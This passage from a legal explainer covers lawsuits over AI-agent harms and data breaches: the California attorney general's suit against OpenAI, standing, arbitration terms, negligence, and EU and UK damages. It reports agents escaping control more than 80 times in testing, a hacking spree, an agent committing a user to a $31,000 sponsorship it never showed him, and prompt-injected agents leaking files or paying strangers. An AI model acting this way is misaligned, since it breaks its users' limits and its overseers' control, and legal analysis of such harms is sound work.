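Bonta does not have to show that anyone lost money. Proposition 64 restricted private plaintiffs but left the attorney general free to enforce the UCL for the public, and the state can sue over a public nuisance without any injury of its own. He argues that businesses, governments and ordinary people should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A company that sued over those costs in federal court would probably lose under *Clapper*, but Bonta can include them in the harm to the public.

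An attorney general can also issue subpoenas before suing, which partly solves the problem that defeated the Gmail users, who could not see Google's records until they had got past a motion to dismiss. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that no private plaintiff could have obtained. Bonta complains that he got little else except public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation.

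OpenAI's spokesperson, Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. There is some truth in this. Evaluators such as the nonprofit METR have testified to Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). But common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable, and courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless.

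The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The UCL allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 80 escapes as one violation, the most it could impose would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards, and a court might count each misleading message, or each person who received one, as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, over misleading material about its pelvic mesh implants. Penalties go to the government, so Hugging Face would receive none of the money.

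The nuisance claim is less predictable. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier, knowing it was poisonous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, however, a judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance claim that several California local governments had brought against makers of opioid painkillers. When the lead paint case came to trial, the paint was still on people's walls, whereas OpenAI can say that the July attack is over. Bonta will therefore have to persuade the court that the company's testing remains a danger. The 80 other incidents support that argument, unless OpenAI can show that it has since changed how it runs its tests.

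### Other attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's power to enforce its consumer protection law in the public interest. On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. These suits are mostly about children and misleading claims of safety, but some also ask courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values.

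A suit by a state would also be the most realistic route for the retired teacher who worries that criminals will use a stolen model. She cannot sue over her own small risk, but a state could sue a developer that stored a dangerous model on a badly protected server, perhaps even before anyone stole it. She cannot make the state sue, though. An attorney general chooses which cases to bring, has a limited budget and usually has to win elections.

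### Staying out of federal court

A defendant can normally move a case from state to federal court, a step called removal, if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court. None of the three California suits appears to have been removed so far. All the claims rest on state law, so the usual ground for removal would be that the two sides come from different states. A company sued in its home state cannot use that ground, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Defendants cannot use it against Bonta either, because a state does not count as a citizen of any state.

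OpenAI would also have to show that LASST has standing in federal court, because that burden falls on the side that wants to be there. It would have to argue that LASST's dozens of hours are a real injury under Article III, despite a unanimous Supreme Court decision pointing the other way.

### A fixed sum for stolen records

State law can also help ordinary victims who have not yet suffered a loss. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a California resident can sue a business if a thief takes certain unencrypted personal information because the business did not keep reasonable security. This information includes a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or medical details. Without showing that anyone misused the data, the resident can claim actual losses or a fixed sum, currently between $107 and $799 per incident, whichever is greater.

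In Virginia's federal courts, at most 600 of the accounting firm's 10,000 clients could plausibly claim damages. If all 10,000 lived in California and the firm's revenue were over about $26.6 million, one of the thresholds at which the act applies, they could all sue in state court. Their claims would be worth between $1.07 million and $7.99 million in total, but they would still have to prove that it was unreasonable to let an email assistant that reads strangers' messages open every client's file.

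The California Invasion of Privacy Act, which the Gmail users invoked against Google, lets plaintiffs recover $5,000 per violation even if they suffered no actual damage. If the federal court dismisses the users' amended complaint too, they could sue in state court, but they would still need facts suggesting that Gemini read their messages.

### Illinois and the limits of state courts

State courts are not always more generous. Rebecca Petta was a patient of Christie Clinic in Illinois. In 2021 an intruder spent about a month in one of the clinic's business email accounts, apparently to intercept a payment to a supplier. The account may have held patients' Social Security numbers and insurance details, and the clinic warned everyone who might be affected. Petta sued in state court, saying that she was at greater risk of identity theft and that someone had used her phone number and city in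 a loan application under another name.

In *Petta v. Christie Business Holdings* (2025), the Illinois Supreme Court held that Petta had no standing. Illinois courts don't have to follow federal standing law, but the court reached much the same result as *TransUnion*, holding that an increased risk of harm is not an injury in a suit for damages. It thought the link between the data breach and the loan application was speculative, since a phone number and a city are easy to find elsewhere and the applicant had not used Petta's Social Security number.

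Someone in Illinois whose driver's licence number has leaked is therefore in a weak position in both state and federal court. This may have given Komorski, the former Uber driver, another reason to sue in California.

Illinois law is quite different for face scans. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before collecting a scan and to store it with reasonable care. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and in 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a person can claim them without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. If Mercor scanned an Illinois contractor's face without proper consent, the contractor could sue even if nobody ever stole the scan.

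Standing is even easier to establish in North Carolina, whose Supreme Court held in 2021 that the state constitution doesn't require an injury in fact and that the violation of a legal right is enough. Bias and Shaw lost in the Fourth Circuit because nobody had posted their licence numbers, but they could have established standing in North Carolina's courts if they had a claim under its law. They might still have lost on negligence, which requires actual damage.

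### Sent back to state court

In many large suits, the company does want to be in federal court. A federal statute lets defendants move most class actions there if the class has at least 100 members and more than $5 million is at stake, even when they are sued in their home state. If the plaintiffs turn out to have no standing, the federal judge must return the case to state court and cannot dismiss it, even when the company itself made the argument about standing.

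Some plaintiffs plan for this. Clearview AI built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, and several people sued it in an Illinois state court for profiting from their biometric data. They deliberately defined their class as people who had suffered no injury beyond the legal violation. Clearview moved the case to federal court, where the plaintiffs argued that they lacked standing. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), the Seventh Circuit agreed and sent the case back to state court.

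Justice Thomas raised this possibility a few months later in his *TransUnion* dissent. He suggested that the company might have won a "pyrrhic victory", because state courts, which are not bound by the federal limits, could become the only place to bring such claims.

Suing again in state court does not always work. A man named Limon sued the convenience store chain Circle K over the form it had used to get his permission for a background check. He lost in federal court because he had no concrete injury, then sued again in California state court. In 2022 a California appeals court also ruled against him. It held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the statute behind *Spokeo* and *TransUnion*, gave him no claim for damages without a concrete injury. Filing in federal court first can also leave a plaintiff short of time, because a federal judge can return a case to state court only if it began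 there. Anyone else has to file a new suit, and by then the deadline may be close.

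## Claims that have standing and still fail: the OpenAI and Mixpanel suit

Jon Woodard, a Californian, sued OpenAI over a data breach in late 2025. OpenAI replied that no court should hear the claim because its users had agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration. Choosing between state and federal court would not have helped Woodard, since the objection applied to both.

### Names and email addresses

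OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to measure how people used the website for its API, which lets developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had copied some of its data. It gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day. The data belonged mostly to API users and included names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account IDs, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The attacker got no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI warned that criminals might use the information to write convincing fake messages, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

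Consumers and businesses sued both companies in federal court in Northern California, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. OpenAI asked the judge to order individual arbitration. Mixpanel asked for dismissal, arguing that the plaintiffs lacked standing and that their claims for negligence, breach of implied contract and unjust enrichment would fail anyway because the plaintiffs were OpenAI's customers, not Mixpanel's.

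The plaintiffs dropped the suit before responding to either motion, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reported on 11 May. They didn't need the judge's permission and could sue again, because neither company had filed a formal answer to the complaint. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* describes a plaintiff using the same rule that month to drop a privacy suit against Perplexity, an AI search company.

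Mixpanel's argument about standing was reasonable, since an email address is much less useful to an identity thief than the Social Security numbers in *McMorris*. Mixpanel might still have lost, as Ticketmaster did with a similar argument. The two motions together were a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. Their contract with OpenAI gave them a claim but probably kept it out of court, and they had no contract with Mixpanel, so they had to persuade a judge that it owed them anything.

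### What users agree to

An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whose rulings the parties can rarely appeal. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that states cannot refuse to enforce a consumer arbitration clause just because it bans class actions. Such clauses are now common.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT and other services for individuals outside Europe, while API customers have separate business terms. Users must arbitrate individually unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account or take a claim to a small claims court. They must also give OpenAI notice and allow 60 days for an informal settlement. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026, soon after Woodard sued, and covers claims that arose before the terms existed.

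The terms cap OpenAI's liability to a user at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) count only six months of payments, disclaim any warranty of security or privacy, and make users responsible for the actions Claude takes for them. If the woman whose agent sent $5,000 to a stranger had been paying $20 a month for it, she could recover at most $240 under OpenAI's formula and $120 under Anthropic's. Both companies apply the cap only as far as the law allows. California does not let a contract excuse fraud or deliberate harm, but a victim of a hijacked agent will usually allege carelessness instead.

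Other providers allow lawsuits but restrict them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic consumer terms*, a summary by a site that monitors such contracts, indicates that Anthropic's consumers can sue in San Francisco. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* lists individual arbitration for Anthropic's business customers. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, the 2026 terms of X, the social network with the chatbot Grok, send users to courts in Tarrant County, Texas, and bar many class actions. The terms also set a deadline of one year for federal claims and two for state claims. Someone who discovers a fraudulent account four years after a breach, like the woman who sued the hospital, could be too late to sue.

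OpenAI also uses its terms to argue that users have no claim in the first place. In a privacy suit in August 2026, it said the plaintiff had consented to terms and a privacy policy stating that her prompts might go to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

### People who did not agree

The accounting firm's clients never accepted the terms of the company that made the firm's email assistant, so the company would struggle to force them into arbitration. They may have signed something with the firm itself, though. In a Missouri data-breach suit in April 2026, a federal judge found that customers had standing but dismissed their claims. The judge also sent two of the named customers to arbitration because of their loan agreements, and left the question open for two others whose facts were in dispute (Mealey's, *Data Breach Suit Dismissed,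 But Some Claims Ordered For Arbitration Resolution* (2026)).

Companies sometimes try to use an arbitration clause in a contract they aren't party to. When ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, Microsoft accused them of dodging the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). The judge refused to send the subscribers to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

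Amplitude, a company more like Mixpanel, had more success. It also analyses how people use other companies' apps, and app users accused it of secretly tracking their locations. In *Atkins v. Amplitude, Inc.*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the users to arbitrate. Mixpanel might have tried the same argument. OpenAI's current terms also extend the cap on damages to its suppliers, so a supplier in Mixpanel's position could argue that it owes each user no more than OpenAI would.

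Children may be able to avoid these terms altogether. On 13 October 2026 a parent sued OpenAI on behalf of two Hawaii children, aged 12 and 16, and a proposed nationwide class. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) says the complaint calls the terms void for minors under California law. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the complaint alleges that a child need only give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue". California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, so this argument has a real chance, though no court has ruled on it.

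### Ten thousand arbitrations

A class waiver matters most when each person's claim is too small to interest a lawyer. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* discusses a May 2026 suit in which the plaintiff accuses OpenAI of letting third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT, and thinks the class has millions of members. The California Invasion of Privacy Act allows $5,000 per violation, so a single user with one violation could claim only $5,000, while a class of one million such users could claim $5 billion.

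Plaintiffs' lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once. The company usually pays most of the fees. If each claim cost it $2,000, 10,000 claims would cost $20 million before an arbitrator had decided anything. Amazon stopped requiring arbitration after customers filed about 75,000 demands over its Alexa voice assistant. Its new terms send disputes to courts in King County, Washington, according to Lundegaard's *How 'Our Terms Have Changed' Affects Class Action Settlements*.

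OpenAI's terms reduce this pressure. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees for each batch. The 10,000 claims would become 200 batches, and if each batch were charged the same price as a single claim, the fees would fall to $400,000.

A court might refuse to enforce a system for arbitrating claims in batches. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit rejected the mass arbitration rules that Ticketmaster had adopted, partly because the results of a few test cases would bind people who had no say in those cases. OpenAI's batches don't bind people that way, which makes them easier to defend.

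Arbitration has one advantage for people like Bias and Shaw, whose licence numbers hackers took but nobody had posted. They would not need to prove the injury that Article III requires, because Article III limits federal courts, not arbitrators. They would still need a valid legal claim and some loss to compensate.

### What negligence requires

Plaintiffs who have standing usually claim negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

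The MOVEit litigation has the most useful ruling on whether a software maker owes a duty to people it never dealt with. In MDL Order No. 22, issued in July 2025, Judge Burroughs let the negligence claims continue. She found that the plaintiffs had adequately described Progress, which makes MOVEit, as "uniquely well-situated to prevent the harm", in a passage quoted by Hagens Berman, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. She also found it plausible that companies using MOVEit directly had failed to protect the data.

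Woodard could have cited this ruling against Mixpanel, and the Mercor contractor can cite it against Berrie AI. But the ruling only lets the plaintiffs gather evidence, and a California judge does not have to follow it. Berrie AI can also point out that it gave LiteLLM away, whereas Progress sold licences.

Some of the companies that relied on MOVEit have settled. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bank of America, Ernst & Young Pay $2.5 Million in MOVEit Case* (2026), the two companies agreed in April 2026 to pay $2.5 million for nearly 200,000 people, or about $12.50 each before lawyers' fees.

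### The A-Line workers

A-Line Staffing is the company whose workers had standing after a ransomware attack but lost on negligence. They alleged that thieves had taken their Social Security numbers and published workers' data on the dark web. One plaintiff had closed several accounts because of fraud. On 27 May 2026 Judge Robert White in Michigan held that standing required only a link between the breach and the injury that was "more than speculative but less than but-for", as Inside Class Actions explains. (A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened.)

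For the negligence claim, the workers did need to show a but-for cause, along with a present injury. They had only pointed out that the fraud came after the breach, and White held that timing and correlation were not enough, according to Bloomberg Tax's *A-Line Staffing Defeats Workers' Lawsuit Over 2024 Data Breach* (2026).

If 10,000 workers have their data stolen and 150 suffer fraud in the following year, when 100 would have suffered it anyway, the breach caused 50 of the 150 frauds. The chance that it caused any one victim's fraud is therefore one in three, but a civil plaintiff has to show a chance of more than one in two. Statistics alone would meet that standard only if the breach more than doubled the usual rate of fraud, and most victims will do better to show that the criminal used details that only this defendant held.

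But White was deciding a motion to dismiss, before the workers had seen any of A-Line's records. Asking them at that stage for a detailed account of how a criminal got the data is demanding, because fraud victims rarely know.

The workers' other claims failed for separate reasons:

- Giving an employer personal data was too incidental to the job to create an implied contract or to enrich A-Line unfairly.
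- A-Line had no special relationship with them that would create a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put their interests first.
- Breach of confidence requires the defendant to disclose something, and here the thieves had taken it.
- A court order to prevent some future breach would not address the one that had already happened.

In February, White had rejected a similar suit against the manufacturer Grede because the employees had not adequately pleaded damages (Bloomberg Government, *Grede Holdings Beats Employees' Lawsuit Over 2025 Data Breach*, 2026). Other judges reach different results. In the same Michigan court, Judge Laurie Michelson dismissed an employee's negligence claim against an assisted-living home but let the implied contract claim continue (Bloomberg Government, *Assisted Living Center Employee Advances Data-Breach Class Suit*, 2025). A Georgia judge did the reverse in a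 case about a container manufacturer (Grande, *Container Co. Must Face Trimmed Suit Over 2023 Data Breach*, 2026). Two weeks after A-Line won, another Michigan suit, over a law firm's breach, survived a motion to dismiss (Smiley, *Mich. Judge Denies Law Firm's Bid To Toss Data Breach Suit*, 2026). Because the results are so unpredictable, lawyers plead five or six claims for one breach.

A suit can also fail because it was filed too early. In February 2026 Judge Burroughs dismissed the MOVEit suits filed before 15 August 2023, when the hackers published the data, because those plaintiffs could not plausibly connect any harm to the breach (Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026)).

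### Losing only money

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Under the economic loss rule, someone who has lost only money usually has to rely on a contract. In 2015, a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in 2019, holding that the businesses could not sue the gas company in negligence, partly because it saw no sensible limit on who else could sue. If a local restaurant lost money, its suppliers would have lost money too, and so would their suppliers.

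This rule is a problem for the woman with the hijacked agent. Her purely financial loss made standing easy to establish, but it is the kind of loss that negligence law is least likely to compensate. She has a contract with the deployer, but if its terms resemble those of the big providers, a contract claim is worth a few hundred dollars at most.

People whose records leak may be better off. Some federal judges in California have held that lost privacy and lost time are not purely economic losses. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court went further in 2018, after hackers stole the data of 62,000 employees of the hospital group UPMC and filed false tax returns in some of their names. It held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it, and that employees can recover financial losses when the duty exists apart from any contract.

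### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Defendants often argue that the hacker's crime, not their own carelessness, was the real cause. The Pennsylvania court rejected this argument because UPMC had created the opportunity for the crime. Similarly, the general rule is that a criminal's act does not excuse a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against that very crime. A company can still argue that the particular type of attack was unforeseeable.

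An AI vendor would find it difficult to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable when OpenAI itself doubts that anyone will ever eliminate it. A vendor may reply that it could not have foreseen the particular hidden message or what the model would do with it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior that courts should ask only whether the general type of failure was foreseeable. Under that test, a vendor that has warned about prompt injection has done much to establish its own duty.

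But the same warning helps the vendor on the next element. If even a careful company can't stop every attack, one successful attack doesn't prove carelessness. Plaintiffs would do better to focus on how much damage the company let a manipulated model do. Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm.

Suppose the accounting firm's assistant has a 5% chance each year of leaking files, and a leak would cost clients $400,000 in total. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. If an employee could prevent most of these leaks by approving every outgoing client file, at a cost of $6,000 in staff time, a careful firm would require that approval, whatever model it used.

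The maker of the model can argue that it warned the firm about the risk and the firm still gave the assistant access to all its files. The clients never received that warning, so the firm can't use it as a defence against them.

### Is an AI system a product?

Under product liability, victims would generally have to prove only that a defective product injured them, not that its manufacturer was careless. But it has been unclear for decades whether software counts as a product, since it can look more like a service or a publication.

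In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring such claims against Character Technologies. Her 14-year-old son had talked at length with the company's chatbot before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. A similar Texas suit also names Google.

Those cases involve physical harm. Product liability normally excludes pure financial loss, so it would cover neither the $5,000 payment nor the Mixpanel leak. It would apply more naturally if a hijacked assistant overheated someone's boiler. A court might also extend it to an assistant that deleted family photographs, if the court counted the files as property.

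Many states also require the plaintiff to identify a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. The car owners in *Cahen* would have found that hard, but users of AI agents can cite tests by Khodayari and colleagues, in which preserving a web page's structure made planted instructions much less effective.

### Dividing the blame

Juries can divide responsibility between several parties, and scholars disagree about how they should do so in cases involving AI agents. Yao would look for the point at which the agent left the task the user had authorised. One of his examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. Looking for contacts was within Heyneman's instructions, but Yao treats the payment as a step that the agent chose and never showed Heyneman.

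Yao sorts such interactions into types. When a person controls each step, he treats the AI as a tool and applies ordinary product rules. When the user sets a goal and the agent plans the steps, he compares the agent to a contractor and asks who controlled the details. If the agent changes its own goals without checking, he would turn to strict product liability and the rules for employees who abandon their work for personal errands. He would also expect developers to build agents that check the limits of a task, flag uncertainty, ask for confirmation and keep logs.

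This seems a sensible way to think about the sofa buyer, who authorised a search, not a payment. But none of Yao's four cases involves an attacker. A stranger diverted the buyer's agent, and a deployer will want the jury to assign much of the blame to the stranger. Section 1714.46 would stop a California deployer from blaming the agent's autonomy. Yao also relies on the interaction log as the main evidence, which is risky if the hijacked agent wrote it.

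How a jury divides the fault can matter less than the rules on who must pay. Suppose her negligence claim survives the economic loss rule, and a jury assigns 20% of the fault for her $5,000 loss to her, 50% to the deployer, 10% to the model maker and 20% to the unknown attacker. In California, each defendant is liable for all of a financial loss except the victim's own share, so she could collect $4,000 from the deployer alone. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the deployer would owe $2,500, and nobody would pay the attacker's $1,000.

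### Class members without an injury

*TransUnion* held that every class member needs standing to recover damages, but left open whether they must show it before a judge approves the class. In *Labcorp v. Davis*, the Supreme Court agreed to decide a related question, whether a court can approve a damages class when some members have no injury. Blind patients had sued the laboratory company Labcorp under a California law that sets damages of at least $4,000 per violation, because they could not use its check-in kiosks. Labcorp said the class included blind people who had never wanted to use a kiosk. The Court heard argument, then dismissed the case in June 2025 without deciding the question. Only Justice Kavanaugh dissented, and he would have held that a court cannot approve such a class.

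That October the Court also declined Nissan's request to settle when class members must show standing (Mealey's, *U.S. High Court Won't Decide Nissan's Question Regarding Class Members' Standing*, 2025). The circuits therefore still differ on how many uninjured members a class may include. The Ninth Circuit has no fixed limit, while the D.C. Circuit thought 12.7% too many in a 2019 case about rail freight prices. In an appeal before the Third Circuit, business groups say that a nationwide class includes people with no proof of injury (WLF, *Kaplan v. TransUnion*, 2026).

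In New York, all 10,000 of the accounting firm's clients could plausibly claim an injury, so the question would hardly arise. In Virginia, 94% of them have no injury, and their lawyer would have to propose a much smaller class. The 500 people whose records are on the dark web would make a good class because a single listing proves the same injury for all of them. The 100 fraud victims are harder to include because each must show that the criminal used data from this leak. The Fourth Circuit recently faulted a trial judge for overlooking how injuries from the same violation can differ, according to Alston & Bird's *Class Action & MDL Roundup* (2026).

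### Obstacles by type of victim

| Victim | Contract terms | Proving the claim | Suing as a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer whose agent paid a stranger | Possible arbitration; low cap on damages | Purely financial loss; user linked the account | Class waiver likely; each payment has its own facts |
| AI user whose details leaked through a supplier, as at Mixpanel | Arbitration with the provider; supplier may try to rely on the same terms | Supplier may deny any duty; misuse is hard to link to one leak | Many members may have suffered no misuse |
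| Client of a firm whose assistant leaked records | None with the AI company; perhaps some with the firm | Linking fraud to the leak; showing the firm was careless | Most members lack an injury in strict circuits |
| Worker whose employer's AI supplier was hacked, as at Mercor | Employer may require arbitration | Duty of the supplier is unsettled | Stolen material differs from worker to worker |
| Paying customer of a flawed assistant that nobody attacked | Warranty disclaimers; arbitration with some vendors | No duty to disclose; price effect is hard to prove | All paid, but perhaps not for the same reasons |
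| Company whose model a rival copied | Its own terms support its claim | Secrecy, and proof that the rival obtained or used the secret | Not needed |
| Business that someone else's agents broke into | Usually none, unless it is also a customer | Knowledge under anti-hacking law; financial loss in negligence | Not needed |
| Member of the public who fears a stolen model | None | No present loss, and usually no standing | A larger group does not create an injury |

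## European law, where lost control of data can count as damage

If the accounting firm's assistant leaks a client's record and nobody has misused it, the client can plausibly claim damages in New York but not in Virginia. European countries have no equivalent of Article III. Anyone who says a company infringed their own legal rights can generally have a court hear the claim, and the two sides then argue about whether that person suffered "damage".

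A US plaintiff who lacks standing in federal court may still be able to sue in state court. But a European judge who finds no damage rejects the claim itself, and the loser usually has to pay part of the winner's legal costs.

### Hackers at the Bulgarian tax agency

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018 and requires organisations to keep personal data secure. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage" that results from a violation of the regulation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations bind national courts, held in 2023 that a violation is not damage by itself, much as the US Supreme Court had held in *Spokeo*, but that national courts cannot reject claims because the damage is not serious enough.

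Later that year the court ruled on a case from Bulgaria. Hackers had broken into the national tax agency's systems in 2019, and data on more than six million people appeared online. Clifford Chance's *Court of Justice of the European Union on GDPR & Cybercrime* (2023) reports that several hundred of them sued because they feared their data would be misused. One, known as VB, sought about €510 in compensation.

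In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the CJEU held that fear that personal data will be misused can be damage, although the national court must check that the fear is well founded. A successful hack does not prove that security was inadequate, but the organisation must prove that its security was adequate. Even when hackers caused the breach, the organisation escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage, as the lawyer Nešpor (2025) explains.

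The rule on proof would help victims of AI systems most. The Gmail users in *Thele* lost partly because only Google knew what Gemini had read. A European claimant must still show that the company handled her data and that she suffered damage, but she does not have to find out what was wrong with its security.

In two 2024 rulings, the CJEU roughly set out when fear that personal data will be misused can count as damage. In January, it held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough, in a case where a shop had given a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and got it back, unread, within half an hour. The June case involved German tax advisers who had posted clients' documents to an old address, where nobody could establish what the new occupants had seen. The court held that fear could be enough if the clients proved it and its effects on them.

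### About €100 for lost control

Germany's highest civil court has gone further and does not require victims to show fear. In 2018 and 2019, strangers entered guessed phone numbers into Facebook's friend search and collected the profiles that came back. Like Elephant's quote form, the feature was working as designed. Data on more than 500 million users appeared online in April 2021, according to DLA Piper's *Germany judgment on non-material damages for loss of control over personal data* (2024).

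One German user, whose name, workplace and gender were in the scraped Facebook data, asked for €1,000. A court in Bonn awarded him €250. The appeal court in Cologne awarded nothing because he had suffered no psychological harm, only a loss of control over his data (2B Advice, *Facebook scraping*, 2024).

In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the Cologne ruling. It held that even a temporary loss of control over data is damage, whether or not the data is misused or the loss has any other noticeable consequence, according to Baker Tilly's *Non-material damages* (2024). It sent the case back to Cologne and said the judges there could value the loss at around €100. According to heise online, it also thought that Facebook's default setting, which let anyone find a user by phone number, broke the GDPR's rule against using more data than necessary.

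The user also won his request for a declaration about compensation for future damage, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). If a criminal uses his data in five years, the user will not have to argue again about whether Facebook was at fault, though he will have to show that the criminal got the data from this leak. American courts offer people like Bias and Shaw no remedy as convenient.

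### Rulings since, and a possible amendment

In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a German €400 because one of its websites had sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. The Commission is subject to a separate law with rules similar to the GDPR's. In September 2025 the CJEU ruled in a case where a bank employee had sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person. It held that annoyance can also count as damage if the applicant proves that he felt it because of the breach. It also held that the GDPR does not itself entitle people to an order preventing future breaches, but that national law may.

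In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would narrow the definition of personal data but leave Article 82 unchanged. Data would be personal only for an organisation that could realistically identify the person, so a supplier that held only account numbers could argue that the data it lost was not personal. In May, Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus recently agreed by EU co-legislators* (2026) described this part of the package as much more contested than the part on AI. By June, EU governments seemed likely to accept less than the Commission wanted, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

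### Envelopes that nobody may have opened

English law started from a stricter position. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users over its tracking of Safari users. He sought the same sum for each of them for loss of control over their data. He suggested £750 each, which would have totalled about £3 billion.

In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously stopped the claim. It held that the Data Protection Act 1998 compensated people for financial loss or distress caused by a breach, not for the breach itself. A court would therefore have to look at each user's circumstances, which it could not do in a single claim for four million people.

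The 1998 act no longer applies, and Britain now has its own version of the GDPR. In August 2019 the pension administrator Equiniti posted more than 750 Sussex police officers' statements to out-of-date addresses, according to Trowers & Hamlins. The statements gave the officers' dates of birth and national insurance numbers. Panopticon's *Data protection damages* reports that the High Court dismissed all but 14 of 474 claims, each for roughly £1,250 to £1,500. The officers whose claims were dismissed could not show that anyone had opened the envelopes.

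In *Farley and others v Paymaster trading as Equiniti* (2025), the Court of Appeal revived the claims. The judges followed the CJEU in requiring no minimum level of seriousness, and held that the officers did not have to prove that a stranger had read anything. They sent the claims back for a judge to decide whether each officer's fears were well founded, according to St John's Buildings' *No threshold of seriousness of harm in data protection claims*. An unopened envelope resembles the letter in a desk drawer, the comparison used against 6,332 people in *TransUnion*, but the envelope had been sent out.

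Bevitt and McCormack point out in *English Court of Appeal Rules on Compensation for Data Breaches* that many of the officers said they began to worry when they received a letter telling them about the mistake. A company that warns people about a leak may therefore cause some of the distress it has to pay for. Most of the blame should still fall on the leak, since without the warning people would not know about a real danger.

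### A client with no sign of misuse

Suppose the accounting firm is German, and its assistant has sent a stranger the records of 10,000 clients. One of the 9,400 whose data has not resurfaced sues. She would point out that the assistant read emails from strangers, and that the firm let it open every client's file and send attachments without anyone's approval. The firm would have to prove that this was adequate security, which would be difficult.

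Losing control of her record counts as damage, so she would not need to find it on the dark web or estimate her risk of identity theft. Her tax number and income are more sensitive than a workplace and a gender, so she might get somewhat more than €100. If all 10,000 clients sued and received €100 each, the firm would owe €1 million.

In England, a victim whose tax records were stolen would be wise to describe her worries in detail. The officers in *Farley* relied only on their fears, so the Court of Appeal did not need to decide whether loss of control alone counts as damage. She has better grounds for fear than the officers did, because a thief took her records deliberately, while their mail was sent to old addresses.

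Users of Microsoft Copilot would still struggle to claim damages over EchoLeak. If a court accepted Microsoft's statement that nobody took their data, it would probably call their fears hypothetical, as in the case of the unread paperwork.

### Software as a product

Article 82 deals with personal data. When an AI system destroys something, the victim may be able to use product liability law, which in Europe too does not require proof of carelessness. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, counts it as one, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. Open-source code that people give away outside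 any business is exempt, but a company that builds such code into its own product is liable for the code's defects.

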